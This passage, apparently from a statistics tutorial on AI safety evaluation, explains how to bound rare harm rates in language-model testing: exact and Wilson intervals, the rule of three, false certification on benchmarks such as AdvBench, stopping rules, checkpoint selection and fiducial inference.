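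Capping the error at 2.5% on each side separately makes the interval even more conservative. At a true rate of 6%, a count of 0 has a probability of 4.5%, so no counts are excluded on the low side. The counts from 0 to 6 have a total probability of 97.1%, more than the 95% needed, but Clopper and Pearson's rule also includes 7 because the probability of 7 or more is 2.9%. The separate caps help an evaluator who cares mainly about underestimating harm, because the upper limit of the interval falls below the true rate in at most 2.5% of repetitions.

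*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals because their coverage can't fall below the stated level. It adds that an exact method is more reasonable for binomial data than for most sampling models, because the binomial distribution often describes the data accurately. The distribution accurately describes results from 50 independently drawn prompts, but not from 1,000 rewordings of 20 prompts, for which an "exact" interval can be far too narrow.

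The next table compares the three methods and the flat-prior credible interval from the first section. For 50 independent answers, coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate.

| Method | Interval after 3 in 50 | Coverage at a true rate of 0.04% | At 0.35% | At 1% | At 6% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.6% to 12.6% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 81% | 94% |
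| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% | 98% | 84% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| Flat prior, central 95% | 2.2% to 16.2% | 0% | 84% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The normal approximation does badly at low rates mainly because a test with no harmful answers has an estimated standard error of zero. The interval is then just 0%, which misses any true rate above zero. At a true rate of 1%, this happens in 61% of tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that, except at rates near 0 or 1, the normal interval was longer on average than three alternatives, despite its poor coverage. They describe that coverage as "persistently poor", even though the interval was in nearly universal use.

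### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Language-model evaluations that report error bars also usually use the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and that developers should report their results with standard errors. He treated the questions as random draws from a much larger population and recommended an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For questions that come in related groups, he used a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

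Miller suggested that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions so that they can detect moderate differences between models, and he relied on the central limit theorem only where the number of questions is large. But many evaluations of frontier capabilities are much smaller because expert-written tasks are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point to a test with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 mathematics problems. On a 20-question test of tool use, they found that normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100% for some models and shrank to a single point for others.

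One study measured coverage by simulating evaluations with known true accuracies. It drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. It then calculated several kinds of interval for each of the 80,000 simulated evaluations and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and flat-prior credible intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

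Much of the shortfall comes from cases where a model gets all or none of the questions right, because the normal interval then has no width and misses the true accuracy. When the accuracy is uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally probable, so these cases occur with probability 2/(n + 1). With 3 questions they occur half the time, so average coverage can't exceed 50%. With 100 questions they occur 2% of the time, which accounts for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points by which coverage falls short of 100%.

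Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters, where a model does better on some clusters than on others. When data were scarce, Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals with too little coverage, as did every method that ignored the clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The simulated clustering was strong, with a median correlation of about 0.6 between answers in the same cluster, so the failures might be milder where questions are less closely related.

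For a single model and independent questions, they recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. For clustered questions, comparisons between models and scores that are not simple averages, they recommend Bayesian intervals, mostly because good alternatives are missing or hard to use. There is an exact method for the odds ratio between two models, based on Fisher's exact test. It guarantees coverage, but with 3 questions per model, 43.5% of its intervals were infinitely wide.

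### Average coverage and coverage at every rate

The design of the main simulation partly guaranteed that the Bayesian intervals would perform well. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. As the first section explained, when the true accuracies come from the prior, 95% of those that produce any given score lie inside its 95% credible interval, so overall coverage had to be 95%. The same would hold for any other prior if the simulation drew its accuracies from it.

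They knew of the issue and repeated the simulation with accuracies drawn from other distributions and with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as that of normal intervals, and a mismatched prior mostly made them too wide. These results are reassuring for benchmark accuracy but less so for rare harms, because none of the single-model checks concentrated on rates below 1%. In the clustered case, the fixed-accuracy checks also still drew the clustering strength from the distribution the Bayesian model assumed.

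In the table, the flat prior does worst at rates below 1%. If a model gives one harmful answer in 2,500 (0.04%), the central credible interval from 50 prompts never contains the true rate, because its lower limit is at least 0.05% whatever the count. An interval that starts at zero when the test finds no harmful answers would avoid this failure. But an evaluator who knows only that average coverage is 95% can't tell where such failures occur. The average can be 95% despite them because a flat prior gives very low rates almost no weight.

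A coverage guarantee that holds for every harm rate matters more when someone can influence the rate. A developer who trains a model until it passes a test may well push its harm rate towards values where a particular rule has poor coverage. With 50 prompts, Wilson's interval has poor coverage near a rate of 0.35%. In Neyman's comparison, the gambler can study the rules of the game and still not improve the odds. The Clopper-Pearson interval offers the same protection for a fixed number of independent answers, but not against a developer who tests many times and reports only the best result.

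The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage guarantee makes it wider than the Wilson interval. After 3 harmful answers in 50, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 15.3 percentage points wide and the Wilson interval is 14.2. For routine comparisons across many models and tasks, the Wilson interval's coverage, which is right on average, seems good enough, and narrower intervals are more informative.

### The bootstrap

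Jo and Wilson's bootstrap resamples whole groups of reworded prompts. When the answers are independent, the evaluator can resample individual answers instead. For 3 harmful answers in 50, resampling individual answers gives an interval from 0% to 14%.

Like the normal interval, the bootstrap interval includes zero, which the data rule out. It also excludes 15%, although a model with that rate would give 3 or fewer harmful answers in 4.6% of tests. This happens because every resample comes from data with a harmful-answer rate of 6%, so the bootstrap imitates the variation that a true rate of 6% would produce, whereas Neyman's construction accounts for the variation at every possible rate. The two approaches nearly agree when there are many harmful and many harmless answers, because the variation then hardly changes across the plausible rates.

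When an evaluation has few items or a result near 0% or 100%, the bootstrap can't supply the information missing from the sample. Drawing more resamples makes the calculation more precise but adds no new answers. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples and still found coverage well below the stated level in small samples.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a product-testing procedure that takes 1,000 bootstrap resamples and compares the resulting interval with a required level of performance. One of its two cases is a fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of frauds. Suppose a detector caught all 50 frauds in a test. Every resample would also show 100%, so the bootstrap interval would have no width. The procedure's final index divides by the distance from the average to the lower limit, which would be zero, so the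 index would be undefined. The Clopper-Pearson interval would start at 92.9%, well below the requirement.

The bootstrap is more useful for large samples and for scores that have no convenient formula. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average of many questions, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Even in those cases, it needs enough data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, its intervals contained the true F1 score too rarely. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found.

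### Choosing a method

The evaluator should first account for dependence between answers, because formulas that assume independent answers can't correct for it. If there are hundreds of clusters of related answers, clustered standard errors or a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters should work reasonably well, provided that the result is not close to 0% or 100%. Neither method is dependable for 20 prompts with 50 variants each, because that gives only 20 clusters.

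One prior-free option is to pick one variant of each of the 20 prompts at random and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the answers. If the prompts are independent, so are the answers, and the method's coverage guarantee holds. But the interval is wide. One harmful answer in 20 would give 0.1% to 24.9%. An approximation that uses all the answers puts the effective sample size into Wilson's formula. For a 6% rate in 1,000 answers that are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, it gives 1.8% to 18%, compared with 4.7% to 7.6% if the evaluator ignores the clusters. This approximation has no coverage guarantee, because the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from the same 20 prompts. A Bayesian cluster model is another reasonable choice if the people relying on the result accept its priors.

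For independent answers, the choice of interval should depend on the number of results of the rarer kind. With 300 harmful answers in 5,000, the normal interval is 5.3% to 6.7% and Wilson's is 5.4% to 6.7%, so the choice hardly matters. With 3 harmful answers in 5,000, the normal interval includes negative rates, and its upper limit is 0.13%, compared with 0.18% for Clopper-Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues warn in their paper's title against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but for rare harms even a few thousand can be too few, and they also reject any fixed cut-off.

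When either kind of result is scarce, the choice of interval depends on how much harm under-coverage could do. Wilson's interval suits internal tracking and comparisons, where occasionally missing the true rate does little damage. Clopper-Pearson is better when wrongly excluding a high harm rate could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

The evaluator also has to choose the method before seeing the result. After 3 harmful answers in 50, the upper limits are 12.6% for the normal approximation, 14% for the bootstrap, 16.2% for Wilson and 16.5% for Clopper-Pearson. If a regulator required an upper limit below 15%, a developer who could choose the method afterwards could pass by using the normal approximation or the bootstrap.

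## Bounding a harm that testing did not find

If an evaluator gives a model 520 prompts and finds no harmful answers, the estimated harm rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. If it were one in a thousand, 59% of such tests would still find no harmful answers. When the count is zero, the normal approximation and the bootstrap give a zero-width interval, but Neyman's construction gives a useful one with a short calculation.

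### The zero-event bound and the rule of three

If the true rate is θ, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The evaluator chooses an error level α, keeps every rate that gives a clean test a probability of at least α, and drops the rest. The highest rate kept solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = α, which gives the upper confidence bound

1 − α^(1/n).

Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, gives a short proof that the matching decision rule works. Under this rule, an evaluator declares the rate to be below a limit ε after n clean answers, where n is large enough that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α. If the true rate is ε or more, the probability of a clean test is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of a false declaration is at most α. Chang stresses that a clean test can support the claim that a rate is below ε, but never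 that it is zero. However long the test is, a low enough positive rate would almost always produce a clean result.

The Clopper-Pearson intervals in the previous section allowed an error of 2.5% on each side. A clean test can't rule out low rates, so an evaluator who wants only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on the upper side. For 520 clean answers, this lowers the bound from 0.71% to 0.57%.

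Taking logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln α. For a small rate, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. The 95% bound is therefore approximately 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in a 1983 medical paper. It always gives a higher figure than the exact bound: 30% instead of 26% for 10 clean answers, though for 520 the two differ by less than 0.003 percentage points. At 99% confidence the rule becomes 4.6/n.

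The exact 95% bound is 0.57% (one in 174) after 520 clean answers and 0.14% (one in 701) after 2,100. To bring the bound below 0.1%, the evaluator needs n clean independent answers, where 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so n must be at least 2,995. A bound below 0.01% requires 29,956 such answers.

These numbers assume that no harmful answer appears. If one does, a bound below 0.1% requires about 4,740 answers. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 answers with none harmful. To have at least a 95% chance, a model needs a true rate of about one in 58,000 or lower. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model's rate exceeds the limit. A developer who expects a rate not far below the limit would do better to plan a larger test that allows several harmful answers.

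Answers to reworded prompts do not count as independent here either. If the 2,995 prompts covered only 100 scenarios and the model treated all wordings of a scenario alike, the bound would be 2.95%. With no harmful answers to examine, the evaluator also cannot estimate how strongly they cluster. The evaluator therefore has to take the correlation from earlier tests or make a cautious assumption about it, unless they count only one randomly chosen wording of each scenario.

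### False certification

Kaur compared eight evaluation suites by size and calculated the probability that a model with a given harm rate would give no harmful answers on each, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. The suites include StrongREJECT, HarmBench and AdvBench, which consist of harmful requests, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test whose 2,100-question Chinese subset was the largest set reviewed. The table gives this probability for these four suites and a hypothetical test of 10,000 prompts, along with the bound that a result with no harmful answers would support. All figures assume independent trials.

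| Test | 95% upper bound if clean | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, 313 prompts | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench, 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench, 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench subset, 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| Hypothetical, 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

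The 73.1% for StrongREJECT is the probability that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes all 313 prompts. It is not the failure rate of the zero-event bound, because an evaluator who reports a rate below 0.95% for that model is correct. The evaluator would be wrong only to treat the clean result as proof of a rate below 0.1%, since 313 clean prompts rule out only rates above 0.95% at 95% confidence. Nor is 73.1% the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which would require a prior.

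AdvBench is large enough to certify that a harm rate is below 1%, but too small to reliably check a developer's claim to have halved a 1% rate. Kaur finds that a test using AdvBench would detect that improvement only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur recommends that developers publish the bound for each harm category instead of only stating that they observed no harmful outputs. They should also report the exact number of trials and harmful results, the number of responses per prompt, and the dependence between responses. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. The model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five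 responses to each prompt. The interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of responses, which is closer to what users experience, can't be recovered from the published numbers.

Expert red-teaming raises the same question of what counts as one trial. If someone sends 100 probes and adapts each to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

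Kaur also recommends fixing the harm categories and decision criteria before testing, keeping some test sets under the control of independent bodies, and having independent evaluators judge whether a test could support the claim made from it. For the rarest harms, developers should say that finding no harm in testing cannot certify the category, and name the other evidence they rely on. This advice assumes that no one could run more than about 100,000 independent trials. AI systems can easily generate more prompts than that, but 100,000 unrelated scenarios are much harder to produce, so the practical limit on independent trials may be lower than the number of prompts they can generate.

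A stronger method of eliciting harm can make each trial more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a dangerous capability and 10% of those that don't. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the capability, so it divides the odds that the model has it by nine. A benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to shift the odds between those rates as much. But the evaluator has to know both of the campaign's success rates. Measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to have the capability, and Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result.

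### A lower bound from token probabilities

Counting harmful answers leaves out the probabilities that a developer can read from the model. At each step of an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses these answer probabilities to calculate a lower bound on the chance that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt.

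The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The algorithm picks a promising partial answer, obtains the probabilities of the next tokens, and runs a harm classifier on each extended text. When the classifier flags a text, the algorithm adds that text's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. The flagged branches don't overlap, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The algorithm favours likely texts that produce activations in the model similar to those of known harmful answers, to find harmful branches quickly. If these choices are poor, the bound is smaller but still valid.

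This lower bound has no confidence level because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities, not from a random sample. It applies to one prompt at fixed sampling settings and takes the classifier's definition of harm as given. Once the classifier has judged a text harmful, it must also never reverse that verdict as the text continues. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a judge that stops counting a dangerous passage as harmful when a correction follows does not. Outside evaluators may be unable to use the method, since many hosted models do not reveal token probabilities (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*).

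Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, and limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was zero, and the upper limit was between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the settings. The tree search raised the lower limit to as much as 6 in 10 million. With a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4, 1,000 tokens covered only about a dozen sampled answers, so the upper limit was roughly 25% to 28%. The tree search's best lower limit for Phi-4 was about 3 in 100 trillion, and it found no harmful answers at the lowest temperature, where sampling is least random.

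These lower bounds show that the model can produce the flagged text, which a sample containing none of it cannot show. They don't help an evaluator who needs to know that harm is rare, because they leave the upper limit unchanged. For Llama, the two limits differed by a factor of about 80,000. In principle, the tree could lower the upper limit too. If complete harmless answers accounted for 97% of the probability, the probability of harm could not exceed 3%. But long answers have so many possible wordings that a search would rarely cover that much. The method seems most useful for finding rare failures that developers can then train against.

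### Kinds of harm that have not appeared

Suppose that in 3,000 test conversations a model sometimes gives bad medical advice or leaks personal data, but never helps with fraud. The evaluator may want a single bound that holds for every kind of harm that did not appear. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for categories such as species in a survey or mutations in tumours. The parameter it bounds is the largest probability among the categories not yet seen. Unlike an ordinary harm rate, this parameter depends on the data, because the sample determines which categories remain unseen.

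Suppose there are M known kinds of harm. A kind with a rate above t stays out of n independent conversations with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−nt). The chance that any of the M kinds does so is at most M times as large. Setting M × e^(−nt) equal to α gives the bound

t = ln(M/α)/n.

Dividing the error level among several statements in this way is called a Bonferroni correction. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.10% for one kind of harm named in advance, 0.20% for 20 kinds, and 0.25% for 100 kinds. The bound grows slowly with the number of kinds, M, because it depends on the logarithm of M.

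Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the kinds of harm that did not appear loses coverage. Suppose each of the 20 kinds occurs independently in 0.1% of conversations. Each then has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the 3,000 conversations tested, and there is a 38% chance that exactly one kind does not appear. An evaluator who corrects for that one alone gets an upper bound of 0.0998%, just below its true rate, so the supposed 95% bound fails at least 38% of the time. The correction has to cover all 20 kinds because any of them could have been the one that did not appear.

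Often nobody can list every kind of harm. Colombi and colleagues prove that, without such a list, no useful bound can depend only on the number of trials and the confidence level. For example, if 10,000 kinds of harm each occurred in half of all conversations, about ten of them would still be absent from a sample of 10 conversations. Their alternative uses the average number of harms per conversation, which can be estimated from the harms that appeared. If the 3,000 conversations contained 30 instances of harm in total, their formula bounds the rate of the most common unseen kind at about 0.19%, however many kinds exist.

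In simulations, the actual coverage of these 95% bounds was typically close to 100%, so they are cautious. But the formula for unlimited categories assumes that different kinds of harm occur independently within a trial. A conversation in which a model has dropped its safeguards may well contain several harms at once, which would violate this assumption. The correction for M known kinds doesn't require independence.

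When no harm of any kind appears, the evaluator can avoid the problem by counting "any harm" as a single event. Each kind of harm is at most as common as harm in general, so the rule of three's upper bound on any harm also applies to each kind. This works only for harms that the graders would have recognised.

### The stopping rule

The bound depends on the rule for ending the test as well as on the number of clean answers, because the rule determines the reference population, which is the set of possible repetitions of the test. An evaluator might restart the count after every harmful answer and stop at the first run of 299 clean ones. Treating that run as a planned test of 299 answers would give a bound just below 1%. If the model's true rate is exactly 1%, a planned test of that length has no harmful answers 5% of the time. But an evaluator who keeps restarting for up to 3,000 answers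 finds a clean run of 299 about 80% of the time, and that run looks the same as a clean planned test.

An evaluator may reasonably want to examine results early, for instance to save money when the answer is already clear. The evaluator can keep the guarantee by dividing the error level α among the looks in advance. Under one schedule, look k receives α/(k(k + 1)). Each share equals α/k − α/(k + 1), so the shares add up to no more than α however many looks there are. With α = 5%, the first three looks receive 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%.

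Suppose the looks come after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 answers, and all the answers are clean. The bounds are then 0.37%, 0.24% and 0.18%. A single planned test of 3,000 answers would have given 0.10%. The bound at 3,000 is 0.08 percentage points higher with three looks because the evaluator can report a bound at any of them, whatever the counts turn out to be.

The correction is unnecessary if the evaluator reports a bound only while every answer so far is clean and stops at the first harmful one. For any true rate of harmful answers, the uncorrected bound falls below that rate only after the clean run passes a certain length, and the chance of reaching that length is at most 5%, whenever the evaluator looks at the results. The correction is needed again if the evaluator continues after a harmful answer, even with a good reason to discard that answer.

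Each share of the error level must be fixed before the results are known. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, prove this for software that checks a document repeatedly for AI-written text. With fixed shares, the software can choose which checks to run as it goes without exceeding the total error level. But if someone sees the results of two independent checks and then assigns the whole 5% to the more suspicious one, the false-alert rate rises to 9.75%.

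A confidence sequence extends the idea to every possible stopping time. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Chang shows that the evaluator can then stop for any reason without losing the 95% guarantee, because if every interval contains the true rate, so does the one at the stopping time. The schedule above gives a confidence sequence for its planned looks.

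To allow a look after every single answer, the evaluator can use a betting argument. For each candidate rate θ, take the probability of the observed answers averaged over all rates with equal weight, and divide it by their probability under θ. If θ is the true rate, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with one unit. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the money ever reaches 20 units with probability at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore drop any θ whose ratio has reached 20. After n clean answers the ratio is 1/((n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ), which gives an upper bound of

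1 − (α/(n + 1))^(1/n).

For 3,000 clean answers, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.37%. Weighting all possible rates equally resembles using a flat prior, but the 95% coverage holds for every true rate, however badly the weights match it. Putting more weight on low rates would give a smaller upper bound after a clean test. An evaluator who needs to check the results only a few times during testing would still do better to plan those checks in advance.

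Colombi and colleagues also use their bounds to decide when to stop sampling. They sample until the bound on unseen categories falls below a chosen limit, and argue that the guarantee for a fixed sample size still holds. It does for the bound based only on M, α and n, because the stopping point is known in advance. Their other bounds depend on the data, so the final sample size does too, and coverage at each fixed size does not by itself guarantee coverage at that size. In simulations, the stopping rules kept their errors at or below 5%, probably because the bounds are so cautious. An evaluator who needs a formal guarantee should use a version designed to be checked repeatedly as data come in.

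### Choosing among checkpoints

A developer usually tests many versions of a model before releasing one. Suppose it saves 20 checkpoints during training, each with a true harm rate of 4%, and tests each on 100 fresh prompts. Each checkpoint has a 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, chance of producing no harmful answers. The chance that at least one of the 20 produces none is 1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰, or about 29%. If the developer releases such a checkpoint and reports its bound as though it had been the only one tested, the reported bound will be 2.95%, which is below the true rate of 4%.

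The Bonferroni correction gives each checkpoint an error level of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. The bound after 100 clean answers becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or about 5.8%, which is above the true rate. The correction also holds when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, although the 29% would change because the checkpoints' results would be correlated. To bring the corrected bound back to 2.95%, the developer would need 200 clean answers per checkpoint, or 4,000 in all.

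Using separate data for certification would usually take fewer answers. The developer uses the 2,000 answers from the first round only to choose a checkpoint, then tests that checkpoint on 100 new prompts. If all the new answers are harmless, the bound is 2.95% with no correction, because the developer did not use the new prompts to choose the checkpoint. If the chosen checkpoint's true rate is 4%, it passes the new test only 1.7% of the time. This takes 2,100 answers in total, but the developer must accept the result, because trying the second-best checkpoint on the same 100 prompts would turn them into selection data.

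Jawad and colleagues apply both methods to guardrails, which are filters that block malicious inputs or unsafe outputs. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model that follows a written system prompt, and the parameter is the share of attacks it misses. They generate 20 candidate prompts from training data, then use separate certification data to calculate a Bonferroni-corrected Clopper-Pearson bound for each. They choose the prompt that lets through the largest share of harmless traffic among those whose bounds meet the target. Finally, they check the chosen prompt on a third set of examples that they have not used before.

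The total probability of error allowed is 10%, which leaves 0.5% for each candidate prompt. To certify a missed-attack rate below 10%, a candidate must catch every attack in a set of at least 51, or miss only a few in a larger set. In 4 of 12 settings for prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in the text a model reads, no candidate qualified, so the method returns no prompt. Wherever a prompt qualified, its missed-attack rate on the final examples was at or below the target.

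A second method of theirs keeps rewriting prompts in response to certification results, which would normally spoil the certification data. To prevent this, the software compares a bound estimated from the training data with the bound from the certification data. If the training bound is more cautious, the software releases only that number, which reveals little about the certification examples. Otherwise it releases a rounded result and counts it against a limited budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out. This method found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, but the prompt sometimes blocked many harmless inputs. With a 10% target on one dataset, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless inputs, while the fixed pool's prompt missed 6% and let through 84%.

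Public benchmarks have no such protection. When developers train on AdvBench or choose checkpoints by their AdvBench scores, its 520 prompts become selection data, and a clean result no longer supports a bound of 0.57% for new prompts of the same kind. Even the developer may not know how many versions were tried, in which case nobody can calculate the right Bonferroni correction. Kaur's proposal that independent bodies control access to test sets would address this, provided that those bodies also limit how many times a developer can submit a model and how much detail the developer gets back.

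## Building a fiducial distribution for a parameter

A confidence interval gives limits at one level, which the evaluator picks in advance. Decisions often depend instead on the probability that a parameter exceeds some threshold. In the invented benchmark of 100 items, the model scored 60%, and the developer had promised extra safeguards unless accuracy was clearly below 65%. Whoever enforces that promise would like to know how probable it is that generalized accuracy exceeds 65%. A Bayesian can calculate this after choosing a prior. Fisher thought that in some problems the sampling model alone is enough to derive a fiducial distribution, which spreads probability over the parameter without a prior. Statisticians have argued ever since about what that probability means.

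### Fisher's argument for one parameter

Fisher used the correlation coefficient, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities rise and fall together. An investigator has four pairs of measurements with a correlation, r, of 0.99. The parameter is ρ, the correlation in the normally distributed population the pairs came from. With only four pairs, r can be far from ρ. In 1915 Fisher had worked out the distribution of r, which depends only on ρ for a given number of pairs.

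If ρ is 0, r exceeds 0.900 in 5% of samples. This 95% point of r rises to 0.969 if ρ is 0.46, and to just under 0.990 if ρ is 0.76. Fisher tabulated these values and then used the table to go from an observed r to a value of ρ. An observed r of 0.99 is at the 95% point when ρ is about 0.765, and for any smaller ρ, an r that high would occur in less than 5% of samples. He called 0.765 the fiducial 5% value of ρ. The true ρ can lie below the fiducial 5% value only when r exceeds its 95% point, which happens in one sample out of 20. So far this is an ordinary confidence limit, and Fraser points out in the encyclopedia entry *fiducial inference* that the interval from 0.765 to 1 fully agrees with current confidence theory.

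The same table could be made for every other level. Let F(r; ρ) be the probability that a sample from a population with correlation ρ gives a correlation of r or less. Before sampling, F(r; ρ) at the true ρ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because r has a 5% chance of landing below its 5% point, a 50% chance of landing below its median, and so on. This holds whatever ρ is. A function of data and parameter whose distribution does not depend on the parameter is a pivot. Setting the pivot equal to 0.95 and solving for ρ gives the fiducial 5% value, setting it equal to 0.5 gives the fiducial median, and running through all levels gives a whole distribution:

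Pr(ρ ≤ c) = 1 − F(0.99; c).

At c = 0.765, F is 0.95, so the formula gives 5%. Differentiating the formula with respect to the parameter ρ gives the fiducial density, −∂F(0.99; ρ)/∂ρ. The construction requires that the statistic be continuous and that F always decrease as ρ increases.

The benchmark score has a simpler pivot, its error (score minus true accuracy). If the standard error is known to be 3.7 points, the error is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.7 points, whatever the true accuracy is. After a score of 60%, the fiducial distribution for accuracy is therefore normal with mean 60% and standard deviation 3.7 points. Its central 95% runs from 52.8% to 67.2%, the same as the earlier confidence interval, and about 9% of its probability lies above 65%.

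### Treating the error as unchanged after the test

The dispute is about whether the 9% is a probability about this model now that the score is known, not about the calculation. *Fiducial inference then and now* (Dawid, 2020) states the disputed step formally. The sampling model guarantees that the pivot, E, is independent of the parameter, so its distribution is the same for every true value. Fisher then treated E as independent of the data too, so that its distribution is the same for every result the test could give, but this does not follow from its independence of the parameter.

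Someone who knows about earlier models cannot treat the error in a benchmark score as unaffected by the score. The score equals the true accuracy plus the error. If accuracies have any ordinary spread across models and the errors are independent of them, scores and errors are positively correlated, because an unusually high score is, on average, partly due to luck. Suppose earlier models from the same developer had accuracies normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The best estimate for a new model that scores 60% is then 55%, so the expected error is 5 points instead of zero.

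Fisher later restricted the fiducial argument to cases where there is no prior information about the parameter and the data are uninformative about the pivot. Dawid calls both conditions vaguely stated. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, shows that this was a retreat from Fisher's position in 1930. Fisher then thought the argument was valid even when a prior distribution was known, because fiducial and Bayesian probabilities referred to different repetitions. Zabell considers this early form of the argument almost indistinguishable from Neyman's confidence intervals.

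Neyman objected that the observed numbers cannot replace the symbols in the probability statement. Before the test, the limits are random and will enclose the parameter with probability 95%, but afterwards they are two fixed numbers, such as 92.99 and 93.01, and the parameter is a third. In 1955 Fisher accused Neyman of violating deductive logic by accepting the general statement and denying the numerical one. Neyman replied in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) that a rule can hold for one kind of object and fail for another, as AB = BA is true of all numbers but not of all matrices. He added two examples suggested by the statistician David Blackwell. A normal variable with mean zero is negative with probability one half, but once its observed value is 1.72, it is absurd to say that 1.72 is negative with probability one half. Two tosses of a fair coin give exactly one head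 with probability one half, but that probability no longer applies once both have come up heads.

The examples show that substitution is not valid in general. They count less against Fisher's own case than Neyman thought, because in both of them the observation leaves no uncertainty. In Fisher's case, observing r = 0.99 leaves it uncertain whether ρ is below 0.765, and the investigator wants some statement of that uncertainty.

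Fisher argued in defence that probabilities always pass from a class to its members in this way. In a letter that Zabell quotes, he compared the fiducial statement to a die, where the frequency in all future throws gives the probability for any particular throw. In *The Nature of Probability*, he uses the example of a birth in the nineteenth century, when nobody could tell a baby's sex in advance. The parents see the birth as unique, but a registrar whose records contain 51% boys treats it as one more case of the same kind.

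The comparison works only if the person has seen nothing that distinguishes the case from others. Someone who has not looked at a die under a cup has no reason to give any face a probability other than one sixth. But an evaluator who applies the 9% has looked at the score, and the score depends on the error. Fisher later addressed this by adding the condition that nobody can recognize a subset of cases in which the frequency differs.

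### Solving for the parameter and redrawing the noise

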